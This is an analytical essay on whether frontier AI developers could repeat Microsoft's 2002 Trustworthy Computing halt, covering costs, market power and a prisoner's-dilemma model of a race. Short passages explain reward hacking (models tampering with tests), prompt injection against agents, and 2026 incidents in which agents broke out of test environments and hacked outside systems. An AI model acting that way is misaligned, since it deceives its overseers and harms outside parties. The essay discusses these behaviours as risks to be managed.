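# Whether Frontier AI Developers Face a Trustworthy Computing Moment

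## What Microsoft did in 2002 and what would count as a repeat

Trustworthy Computing was a company-wide initiative at Microsoft to put security, privacy and reliability ahead of new features. Bill Gates, then the company's chairman and chief software architect, began it with a memo to all employees on 15 January 2002. In 2001, internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers, had spread widely among machines running Microsoft's software. Soon after the memo, the company stopped work on new Windows features so that its programmers could take security training and search existing code for flaws. In 2004 it made the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a process for building secure software, compulsory.

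The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a complaint that Microsoft faced in 2002, that they rush products to market and deal with the dangers afterwards. A "Trustworthy Computing moment" in AI would occur if outside pressure made a leading developer stop, put safety ahead of new capability, and adopt a lasting, mandatory process.

### From the worms to a compulsory process

The Code Red worm struck in July 2001 and Nimda in September. Both exploited flaws in Internet Information Services, Microsoft's software for running websites. In a collection of recollections Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary, the security engineer Michael Howard writes that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of the product. Christopher Budd, who had joined Microsoft's security response team in April 2001, recalls in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy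 Computing memo* (2012) that the team handled reports of flaws in every Microsoft product but sat in the marketing organisation for Windows Server. He writes that product groups resisted fixing these flaws so often that the team kept a list of their usual excuses, including that nobody would find a flaw because nobody had found it so far.

Part of the remedy existed before Gates wrote to the staff. Howard belonged to a small group, the Secure Windows Initiative, that advised individual product teams. The advice worked but could not reach everyone, and the same questions about code kept coming back, so Howard and a colleague, David LeBlanc, put the answers in a book, *Writing Secure Code*. In October 2001 the team building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, showed Howard some security bugs it had found. The team then paused development to train its staff and look for more.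 In December Howard spent two hours explaining software vulnerabilities to Gates and gave him a copy of the book. Meanwhile, Craig Mundie, the chief technology officer, had been drafting a company-wide programme.

The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces the full text of the memo. Gates named Trustworthy Computing the highest priority for all of Microsoft's work and defined it as computing that is as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony. In the best-known passage, he wrote that when faced with "a choice between adding features and resolving security issues", "we need to choose security." Similarly, if a feature might compromise privacy, staff were to solve that problem first. Both rules applied at every stage of development and to every kind of software. Gates also announced security training for all developers and promised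 "intensive reviews" of code in the Windows division over the coming months.

The memo contains no deadline, no test that a product must pass before sale and no penalty for a manager who ships anyway. It also contains no explicit order to halt.

Outsiders had reason to doubt the initiative. The Register warned of "another PR smokescreen", and Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, a news report in the trade weekly eWeek, described an effort to repair Microsoft's reputation as the launch of .NET approached. The analyst Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the top executive and covered every product group. Budd, who has an insider's loyalties but did not help write the memo, concedes that it served to blunt criticism but says it was also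 real, because resistance from the product groups fell away.

The Dutch trade paper Computable reported that the memo's first consequence was a temporary halt to work on a new operating system, which affected 7,000 programmers. In March 2002, Mundie said that security would take precedence even over backward compatibility, the ability of new versions to run old programs, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Priority No. 1* (2002).

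None of this ended the crisis. The Slammer and Blaster worms came in 2003, and Budd judges them more damaging than the worms of 2001. Microsoft continued its security work. It moved its security fixes to a monthly schedule in 2003, made the SDL compulsory in 2004 and published the method in 2008.

The published SDL has seven stages: training, requirements, design, implementation, verification, release and response. Staff first learn secure practice, and the team then sets the security standard its product must meet. During design, engineers work out how an attacker might abuse the product. They write the code with approved tools and test the running program by, for example, feeding it malformed input. The product goes through a final security review before release, and afterward the team follows a prepared plan whenever someone reports a flaw. The final review is a gate, meaning that work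 can't pass it until it meets stated conditions. This made Gates's rule enforceable, which the memo had not done.

### How developers train and release an AI model

Unlike Windows, which programmers wrote line by line, an AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and other data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not behave reliably. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, or give instructions for a crime.

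Post-training shapes how the model behaves. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The aim is alignment, which Stamos defines in the Stanford University lecture *AI Safety Part I* as getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. But a score only approximates those goals. If the developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, a model that tampers with the tests earns the same score as one that writes good code, and training will strengthen the tampering. Researchers call this reward hacking.

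An engineer who finds a coding flaw can locate the faulty instruction, change it and test the repair. A model's tendency to cheat on tests can't be traced to a single instruction, because training has spread it across the weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned. The developer's usual remedy is more training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

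Developers decide before release whether to hold a model back. They test the finished model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and add filters and monitoring. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can change or withdraw a model centrally. Microsoft had no such control in 2002 and had to persuade millions of customers to install each fix. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall these "open-weight" models, and users can remove the safeguards.

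Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, traces how these policies spread. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, sixteen agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

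Frontier AI developers, or AI labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, published in September 2026, lists the top American developers as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier that year. Chinese companies make most of the open-weight models that American businesses are trying.

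### Earlier comparisons with AI

Security writers have cited the 2002 memo before. On its tenth anniversary, Budd argued that other technology companies needed memos of their own, this time about mobile and cloud computing, and named the chiefs of Amazon, Google and Facebook as the people to write them. Kevin McDonald, an executive at the security firm Alvaka, quotes Gates's rule in The MSP Summit's *AI Security Crisis* and accuses AI developers of repeating the early internet's rush for market share. McDonald wrongly lists viruses from 1999 and 2000 as if they had followed the memo, but makes the important point that AI, unlike earlier software, is not static code that a company can test, harden and ship in a locked form.

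Second Thoughts' 2025 newsletter essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares AI agents to Windows 95, which let any program do anything to any data on the machine. Thousands of applications relied on that freedom, so Microsoft could not repair the design. Instead, it spent years moving customers to a different operating system, Windows NT, and finished only when Windows XP became the mainstream version. The essay argues that AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf with tools such as a web browser, are similarly open. An agent that reads a web page or an email may obey commands an attacker has hidden there, a trick called prompt injection. According to the essay, computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system in 1995, but nobody knows how to make AI secure "even in principle".

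If that history is right, programmers during the Windows halt of 2002 had the advantage of hunting for bugs in the newer design, which could be made reasonably secure by finding and fixing its flaws. The same two months spent on Windows 95 would have achieved far less.

Other writers draw on the history of computer security without focusing on Microsoft. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) uses past mistakes in cybersecurity to argue that developers should design models for security from the start, since current defences do not stop new attacks. In Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), Lisa Thee, a commissioner at the Global Council for Responsible AI, recommends following the security field's practice of cooperation between rivals and with government.

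Gates, who wrote the 2002 memo, has not proposed a second one and now looks to Congress for a remedy. Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that Gates was preparing a campaign on AI safety, would personally press chief executives and wanted much stronger regulation. In December, Gates's *My open letter to Congress about AI* called the analogy between AI and the personal computer or the internet "totally misleading". The remark concerns how fast and how deeply AI will change society, so it does not settle whether software security is a good guide to AI safety.

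None of these writers asks whether the whole sequence of 2001 to 2004 could happen again at an AI lab, so the comparison is a hypothesis. A useful test has to start with what made the original sequence possible.

### Six conditions for a repeat

Six circumstances stand out in Microsoft's case. Each visibly contributed to the outcome, though one case is not enough to prove that all six were necessary. Each also raises a question about AI developers.

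1. Customers felt the crisis. The worms disrupted the customers' own operations, and some of them thought about leaving. The AI incidents of summer 2026, in which agents broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems, alarmed researchers and the public. Harm to paying customers is a different kind of pressure.

2. Buyers and governments had leverage. Government agencies and financial companies were among the large customers complaining about Windows. Gates admitted in the memo that corporations were holding back from online business because existing platforms were not good enough, and Microsoft was about to ask those corporations to adopt .NET.

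3. The company could pay for a halt. Microsoft took thousands of programmers off feature work and absorbed the expense.

4. It had a process to adopt. The training material, the code reviews and the rehearsal on .NET all came before the memo. Frontier safety frameworks are the nearest equivalent in AI, though a company can publish a policy without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

5. The process could remove the flaws. Howard's team met the same mistakes again and again, and a mistake that recurs is one that training and tools can prevent. Lee Holmes, a Microsoft security architect, recalls in the Microsoft collection that changing a few compiler settings (the compiler turns source code into a working program) protected software against entire classes of attack. Even so, James Forshaw, an outside researcher writing in the same collection, doubts that any initiative could rid a complex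 product of all its security bugs. For AI this is the most doubtful of the six, because learned behaviour has no faulty line to correct.

6. Enforcement outlasted the crisis. The SDL is still in force, and Microsoft (2026) has described its extension to risks specific to AI. *Security Mindset*, an essay applying two decades of software-security experience to AI, reports that leadership support, by which it means incentives, was the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects. That is one practitioner's observation, but it fits what Budd saw at Microsoft.

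A memo alone would not count as a repeat. Microsoft had announced two security initiatives in the year before Gates wrote his, and neither had changed the company. The AI industry already has documents of this kind. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up, and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX publicly agreed.

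A short pause alone would not count either. The closest case so far is a delay at Anthropic, which Amodei disclosed on 30 November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could strengthen its safeguards first, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). This is a real sacrifice in the middle of a race, and it resembles the Windows halt of early 2002. But that halt mattered because of the compulsory process that came two years later, and if Anthropic resumed its old routine after the delay, it would have no comparable process.

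A repeat would require a leading developer to stop or hold back capability work under outside pressure, commit to a binding process with gates, and keep following it after attention had moved on. The most convincing evidence would be a company holding back a valuable model because the model had failed a gate, in a year without a scandal. A law imposing the process would count as much as a company's own rule. Further incidents would not disprove a repeat, since Microsoft suffered its worst worms after the memo. Confirming a repeat would take time. On Microsoft's timetable, a change that began in autumn 2026 would not produce a compulsory process until late 2028.

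## Why Microsoft could afford to stop

Microsoft's security stand-down in early 2002 halted Windows feature work and took more than 8,500 engineers off new code for about two months. The company put the cost at more than $100 million, less than 1% of its operating income that year. Microsoft also had a near-monopoly in desktop operating systems, so customers who disliked a delay had few alternatives. AI developers have close rivals, so if the halt depended on that near-monopoly, Microsoft's example is a poor guide to what they can do.

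### Two months without new code

Microsoft had planned the stand-down before Gates sent his memo, according to Steve Lipner, then its director of security assurance, whom Stevenson interviewed in September 2002 (*Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*). In December 2001 Lipner's group drew up a plan for Windows, modelled on the .NET team's recent halt, which had involved between one and two thousand people, and senior managers approved it. In January the group wrote training material and built a database in which an individual developer had to sign off every file in Windows. In the last week of January about four instructors taught 8,500 people to write secure code, filling a 950-seat room ten times.

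Ordinary work stopped on 1 February. Teams began with threat models, which are analyses of how an attacker could reach a part of the system and how much damage would follow. They used these to decide what to check first, then reviewed the code and attacked the running product. They gave sample code top priority. It does not run as part of Windows, but outside programmers copied it into their own applications and would have copied its flaws too.

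*Microsoft developers feel Windows pain* (Lemos, 2002) reported in the first week of February that more than 70 teams had submitted plans, each with its own measure of when the work was finished. Teams also looked for features they could switch off. Michael Howard, who ran much of the training, told Lemos that program managers needed a good reason to leave a feature on by default if fewer than 90% of its users wanted it. The stand-down also led Microsoft to reverse the order in which Windows searched folders for shared code libraries. Earlier versions searched the current folder before the system's own folder, so an attacker could plant a false library under a familiar name.

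By the end of March, the teams had agreed on their design changes and started to fix the flaws they had found. They finished and tested the fixes within the normal development cycle, so the halt had no clear end date, which may be why estimates of its length differ. *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) gives two months, while *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) gives 10 to 12 weeks. Both are at least twice as long as the plan, which *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) described in February as a one-month suspension.

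According to Thurrott, the halt delayed three releases: Windows .NET Server (the next version for server computers) and collections of fixes for Windows XP and Windows 2000. Executives told Lemos that the delivery schedules already allowed for the work. But NT Compatible reported that David Thompson, the vice president for Windows server products, later told a conference in Barcelona that the halt had put schedules back. In September Lipner still expected the server product by the end of 2002, but Microsoft launched it in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003. Lipner's forecast had already taken the halt into account, so the last few months of delay probably had other causes.

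The Windows pause was the largest of several. A Microsoft spokeswoman had told IT World Canada that each division would stop writing new code for about a month. Lipner confirmed that the teams behind Office, the Exchange email server, the SQL Server database and two other products paused in turn between March and July, for one to two months each.

Counts of the people involved vary because they were made at different times and cover different groups. The 7,000 in press reports goes back to a New York Times article by John Markoff of 17 January 2002, which a slide published by USENIX, a computing association, cites as its source. *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (Bekker, 2002) summarised the article as saying that Microsoft intended to train 7,000 systems programmers and stop work on new operating systems for all of February. Four days after the article appeared, Cliff Reeves, a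 Microsoft vice president, also spoke of about 7,000 engineers but included the word-processing and email groups, according to a news report quoted on a security mailing list in *RE* (Garner, 2002).

The higher figure, 8,500, comes from people inside the company speaking after the event. Lipner used it for the people trained, who included testers and program managers as well as programmers. In an email to customers on 18 July 2002, preserved in the mailing-list archive of KCLUG (2002), a Linux users' group, Gates wrote that development work by "more than 8,500" engineers had stopped. This is the better number for the stand-down as it happened, and it equals about 41% of the 20,800 people that Microsoft's *Form 10-K for the fiscal year ended June 30, 2002* (2002) lists in product research and development.

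### What the halt cost

The $100 million figure also comes from Gates's July email. He wrote that Microsoft had expected the stand-down to take 30 days, but that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. Some news reports were less clear about what the figure covered. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) applied it to six months of security work and attributed most of it to the stand-down. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) gave it once as the cost of the whole campaign and once as the cost of the stand-down.

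Thompson's narrower account attributed $100 million of working time to the server team alone, close to 5,000 people over two months. He expected other teams to incur similar costs, so the total for all the stand-downs was probably well above $100 million. By April 2003 the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, was citing a $200 million investment in Trustworthy Computing, as MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) reported from the server launch.

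By Thompson's numbers, the halt cost $20,000 per person over two months. That is a rate of $120,000 a year, about what a software engineer might have cost an employer at the time, so the famous $100 million looks like payroll. Microsoft would have paid most of it anyway, for work on features. The figure leaves out any sales lost because products shipped late, and nobody at Microsoft seems to have published an estimate of those.

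The results below for the year to 30 June 2002 come from Microsoft's annual report (Microsoft, 2002), except the research and development figure, which comes from its regulatory filing for the same year.

| Fiscal 2002 | Amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.37 billion | 0.35% |
| Research and development | $4.31 billion | 2.3% |
| Operating income | $11.91 billion | 0.84% |
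| Cash and short-term investments | $38.65 billion | 0.26% |

Microsoft earned the cost of the stand-down in about three days. Even Ballmer's figure of $200 million was only 1.7% of a year's operating income. Microsoft (2002) recorded a charge of about $660 million for consumer lawsuits that year, more than six times the cost of the stand-down. The company had no material long-term debt.

The halt had no visible effect on Microsoft's operating income, which was $3.30 billion in January to March 2002, the quarter that contained it, up from $3.00 billion a year earlier (Microsoft, 2002). Revenue in any one quarter depended very little on the programmers' work in that quarter. Windows XP had gone on sale the previous October. Computer makers paid Microsoft $9 billion over the year to preinstall its products, mostly on PCs, and more business customers were moving to multi-year licences, under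 which they paid in advance for versions that did not yet exist. Under such a contract, a late release cost Microsoft less than it would have cost a company that had to sell each new version separately.

### Why customers could not easily leave

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold for personal computers in the United States in 2002. A court had already ruled that Microsoft had monopoly power in PC operating systems.

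The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In November 1999 the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that the company had monopoly power in operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs and had held more than 90% of that market throughout the previous decade. What Jackson called the "applications barrier to entry" protected this position. A new competitor would have needed thousands of applications to attract many customers, but programmers wrote for the operating system that already had the most users.

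In June 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had monopoly power and ruled that it had broken the law to protect its monopoly, mainly through its campaign against Netscape's web browser. The court also overturned an order to split the company in two. Microsoft and the Justice Department agreed to settle that November, but several states rejected the deal and were still seeking tougher remedies when the Windows programmers stopped work.

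Microsoft had built its own browser into Windows more tightly than users needed. One of Jackson's lesser findings was that this made it easier for a virus that entered through the browser to infect the rest of the system.

Leaving Windows would have cost a business much more than the price of another operating system, because it would also have had to replace its applications, convert its files and retrain its staff. Geer and colleagues argue that Office locked customers in even more than Windows did, because anyone who exchanged documents with Office users needed Office too. A company angry about the worms could complain or postpone an upgrade, but moving thousands of desktops to another system was rarely practical.

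### Whether the monopoly made the halt possible

A month before the memo, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson presented an economic explanation for insecure software in *Why Information Security is Hard*. He pointed out that software becomes more valuable as more people use it, that extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and that customers find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to end with one dominant firm, so each competitor hurries to get in first. Strict security makes applications harder to write, which puts off the outside programmers each firm has to win over. Anderson concluded that the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is therefore rational. In *Security Economics* (2012), he applied this argument to Windows, blaming its insecurity on Microsoft's need to court developers as it competed with the Mac and IBM's OS/2.

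Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) describes a second stage of the theory. Once a vendor has captured its market, it adds security, even too much of it, to lock its customers in.

The stand-down only partly fits this pattern. Microsoft neglected security while it was winning the desktop market and turned to it afterwards, but finding and removing flaws does little to stop customers from leaving. Palladium, a plan to combine Windows with special security hardware, fits the second stage better. Gates promoted it in the same email that gave the cost of the halt. Anderson thought Palladium would do more to tie users to Windows and Office than to keep their machines free of infection.

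In September 2003, Geer and six other security specialists noted that Microsoft had recently become willing to delay products for security reasons. They took this as an admission of monopoly power, reasoning that only a monopolist no longer needs to ship on time.

Their main argument, however, is that the monopoly itself was the danger. When nearly all computers run the same software, they share the same flaws, and a worm that can infect one can infect almost all of them. They compare this to a farmer who plants a single crop and loses everything to one blight. They add that Microsoft deliberately tied its products together to make them hard to replace, and that the resulting complexity caused more flaws. They wanted governments to require variety, for example by barring any operating system from running on more than half of the machines in a critical industry.

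The reasoning about shared flaws is strong, and the worms of 2001 and 2003 bore it out, but the numbers are weaker because Geer and colleagues did not count any flaws. They estimate that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones, assume that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and infer 15 to 35 times as many flaws. A critic on the Cryptography mailing list pointed out that their publisher was a trade association whose members included AOL, Sun and Oracle, although the association said that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. One of them, Bruce Schneier, congratulated Gates on the memo when it appeared, as Fisher reported, so he was not always hostile to Microsoft.

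The history that Geer and colleagues tell also weakens the idea that monopoly explains the halt. They write that Microsoft had long shipped software as early as it could, and that within days so many people depended on each release that its quality hardly mattered. Customers who cannot leave will put up with a bad product as well as a late one. By Jackson's reckoning, Microsoft had dominated the desktop since about 1990, but it did not stop to fix its code until 2002. The monopoly can explain why Microsoft could afford to stop, but something else must have changed to make it want to.

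The order in which teams stopped also fits the theory poorly. The .NET team stopped first, when its product had not yet gone on sale and was about to challenge Java, an established platform. On Anderson's account, a team in that position should ship early and repair later. The SQL Server and Exchange teams stopped too, although they faced strong competitors in Oracle and IBM. But desktop operating systems and applications brought Microsoft $18.9 billion, two-thirds of its revenue, and that income could fund any other team through a month or two without new features.

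### Competition from Linux and Apache

Microsoft had no comparable hold on servers, the machines that run websites and company networks. Linux, a free operating system, competed with Windows there, and Apache, a free program for running websites, was more widely used than Microsoft's Internet Information Services. The rival explanation for the halt is that Microsoft feared losing this market.

Much of the evidence suggests that Microsoft faced competition in server software. Customers who reconsidered Internet Information Services after the worms of 2001 could replace it without paying for a licence. The main release that Microsoft held back was a server product. Microsoft reported in its regulatory filing for the year that Linux was gaining acceptance and that several competitors in large-scale business computing had more customers than it did. Its annual report lists the open-source movement,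 which produces free software such as Linux and Apache, first among the risks to the company. Microsoft warned that it might have to cut its prices if open source spread, and that campaigners were urging governments to require open-source software in their purchases.

Microsoft's plans for growth made the threat more serious. The memo made the security of .NET the company's most important task, and .NET was a bid for a market that Microsoft had yet to win. Even customers who could not easily give up Windows on their desktops were free to ignore .NET. Craig Mundie explained in a March 2002 interview that unless Microsoft built trust, people "won't buy or subscribe to the services, and that'll be the end" (eWeek, *Trusting in Microsoft*, 2002).

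*Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) models two competing platforms whose popularity attracts attackers. In equilibrium, a platform's market share equals the square root of its competitor's vulnerability divided by its own. A leader must therefore keep investing in security to hold its share, whereas in Anderson's account a firm becomes dominant first and can take its time over security afterwards. Arce's result is mathematical and does not test what motivated Microsoft in 2002, but it shows that a dominant firm can have a competitive reason to fix its security flaws.

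Competition does not explain all the facts. Microsoft's revenue from server operating systems grew by 10% in fiscal 2002, so any loss to Linux was a fear for the future. The annual report's discussion of open source focuses on price and the lack of a company to hold responsible, and does not suggest that customers were leaving because of worms. Office also had a stand-down, though it was as dominant in its market as Windows was on the desktop. Competition may have started the programme, but a company-wide order extended it to teams with no serious rival.

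Microsoft probably stopped when it did because of the worms. Lipner told Stevenson that Microsoft first responded to Code Red and Nimda with tools to help customers protect their systems. It then asked how to get ahead of the problem, and largely for that reason concluded that security deserved the whole company's attention. Cherry (2003), in *Slammer Worm*, writes that Code Red forced the Windows group to re-examine its approach, and that the Slammer worm of January 2003 was the equivalent shock for the SQL Server group. Cherry worried that every product group might need its own crisis. This oversimplifies a little, since the SQL Server team had already held its stand-down in 2002, and Slammer exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a fix six months earlier.

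The evidence favours competition and the worms as the reason Microsoft stopped, and its monopoly as the reason it could do so at little cost. Microsoft had held that monopoly for a decade without stopping. In 2001, customers began to see the insecurity for themselves, just as the company needed them to trust a new product. Anderson's argument that shipping early pays may therefore hold only when buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, and after Nimda many could.

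Cost is therefore less of an obstacle for other companies than Microsoft's accounts might suggest. A firm with a tenth of Microsoft's operating income would have spent 8.4% of a year's operating income on the same halt, which is painful but survivable. Other companies would find it harder to match Microsoft's freedom to lose two months on its main product without losing customers. A company without that freedom could gain by stopping only if its buyers minded an unsafe product more than a late one.

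## Whether AI developers competing with each other can afford to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest companies whose only business is AI, could easily pay their staff through a two-month halt, but they lack Microsoft's hold on its customers. Their best models are about equally capable and have the same list price, so a developer that stops alone can lose business quickly, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Each would lose far less if every leading developer stopped together. But nobody has built a way for developers to check that the others have stopped, and competition law makes a private agreement to stop risky.

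### The market in late 2026

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), a report on the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A run rate scales up about a month of sales to a full year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September. OpenAI was heading for a run rate of about $70 billion in November, Parekh (2026) estimates in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion by August.

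Anthropic makes a modest profit. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's IPO prospectus, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. The prospectus also shows a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing the company's notes as its share price rose. OpenAI's last known full-year result was much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites audited accounts, obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, that show an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion. Close to half of OpenAI's costs that year were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

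| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue, autumn 2026 | $81 billion | heading for about $70 billion |
| Latest known operating result | 11% adjusted margin, July to September 2026 | $20.9 billion loss, 2025 |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion | about $750 billion |
| Value, late November 2026 | about $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion (last private funding round) |
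| Best public model on Epoch AI's capability index | about 174 | about 174 |

Both companies have enough money for a brief halt. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Its commitments are the greater worry. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, and some contracts require Anthropic to pay for computing capacity whether it uses it or not. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements, and that its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

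These contracts do not in themselves make a halt in training expensive, because a developer can keep selling its existing models, as Microsoft did with Windows XP, and use the idle chips to serve customers. Anthropic could probably find a use for them, since it has admitted that it underestimated how much computing it would need. The danger is a fall in sales, because the payments are fixed.

Businesses and consumers favour different suppliers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI was far ahead among consumers, with 800 million people using ChatGPT each week in October 2025, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. These figures are old for this market. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic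 at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them at least $10 million.

New models now arrive so often that a developer that halted for as long as Microsoft did would miss about one release. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 by July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Parekh lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. That is about one model every two months from a single company.

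In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes them as closing the gap. If they trail by only a few months, they would soon catch up even if every closed developer stopped.

Google, Meta and Microsoft can draw on profits from other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025 and Meta about $60 billion, while Microsoft made about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. Most of this came from advertising, office software and cloud computing. For these companies, as for Microsoft in 2002, the direct cost of a halt would be small relative to profits. They might still hesitate, because AI could take customers from their main businesses. For example, a good chatbot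 competes with Google's search engine even if another company builds it.

### When it pays to stop alone

A developer gains by stopping alone when

h > D + L

Here h is the expected harm that the halt prevents, counting only harm to the developer. D is the cost of the delay, and L is the business lost to rivals in the meantime.

For Microsoft in 2002, D was about $100 million. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that rivals would have taken $50 million of business during the delay, bringing the total cost to $150 million, and that without a halt there was a 20% chance that angry customers would withdraw $3 billion of purchases. If the halt cut that chance to 10%, then h was 10% of $3 billion, or $300 million. Microsoft would have gained by stopping, because h was twice the total cost. It would have broken even if the halt had cut the chance by only five percentage points.

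Now take an AI developer with revenue of $80 billion a year, about the size of Anthropic. Every other number here is invented.

- A two-month halt wastes $1 billion of work (D) and sends 5% of a year's revenue, $4 billion, to a rival (L).
- It lowers the chance of a disastrous incident from 4% to 2%.
- The incident would do $500 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $50 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

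Then h is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, while stopping costs the developer $5 billion, so the developer would be $4 billion worse off for stopping. The world as a whole would still be $9 billion better off. The halt prevents $10 billion of expected damage and costs the world only $1 billion, because $4 billion of the developer's $5 billion cost just moves to another company.

Unlike Microsoft, this developer bears only a tenth of the harm it might cause, and its customers can leave. It is hard to make a developer bear all of the harm when the possible damage is very large, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and any damage beyond the company's total value falls on others. Anthropic warned investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human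 extinction*). A company with large profits from other businesses has more to lose in court, which gives Google a somewhat stronger reason for caution than a developer of the same size with no other assets to seize.

It is uncertain how many customers a developer would lose by stopping, because no leading developer has stopped for long enough to find out. Anthropic's third quarter is some indication. Its revenue grew by 45% over the three months, which Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's own standards. He thinks this was because users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's new one. Customers seem to favor the better model, but Anthropic still grew faster than almost any other company during a quarter in which it had fallen behind. In a market expanding at this rate, a short halt would probably slow a developer's growth but leave most of its existing sales in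 place.

Anthropic's prospectus ties the company's success largely to building the best frontier models, according to Mills. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. A prospectus is supposed to list everything that could go wrong, so this warning may overstate how much a pause of a few months would hurt the company. But most proposals for a pause would restrict automated AI research, which this plan depends on.

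### Why each may race though both prefer a joint halt

Suppose developers A and B are both like the one above, and a disaster at either would hurt both because the public and the government would turn against the whole industry. Each halt then spares both companies $1 billion of expected harm. The table shows each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with what happens if both race, with A's result first. These numbers are also illustrative.

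| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 1, 1 | −4, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

If developers A and B both halt, each avoids $2 billion of harm and pays $1 billion for the delay. If A halts alone, it avoids $1 billion of harm but still pays for the delay and loses $4 billion of business to B. A is therefore $4 billion better off racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and gain nothing, though both would have been better off if they had both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios also uses for the labs' position.

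The dilemma disappears if h exceeds D + L, the condition under which a developer would stop alone. With the figures used here, that would happen only if the developer gained more customers than it lost by halting.

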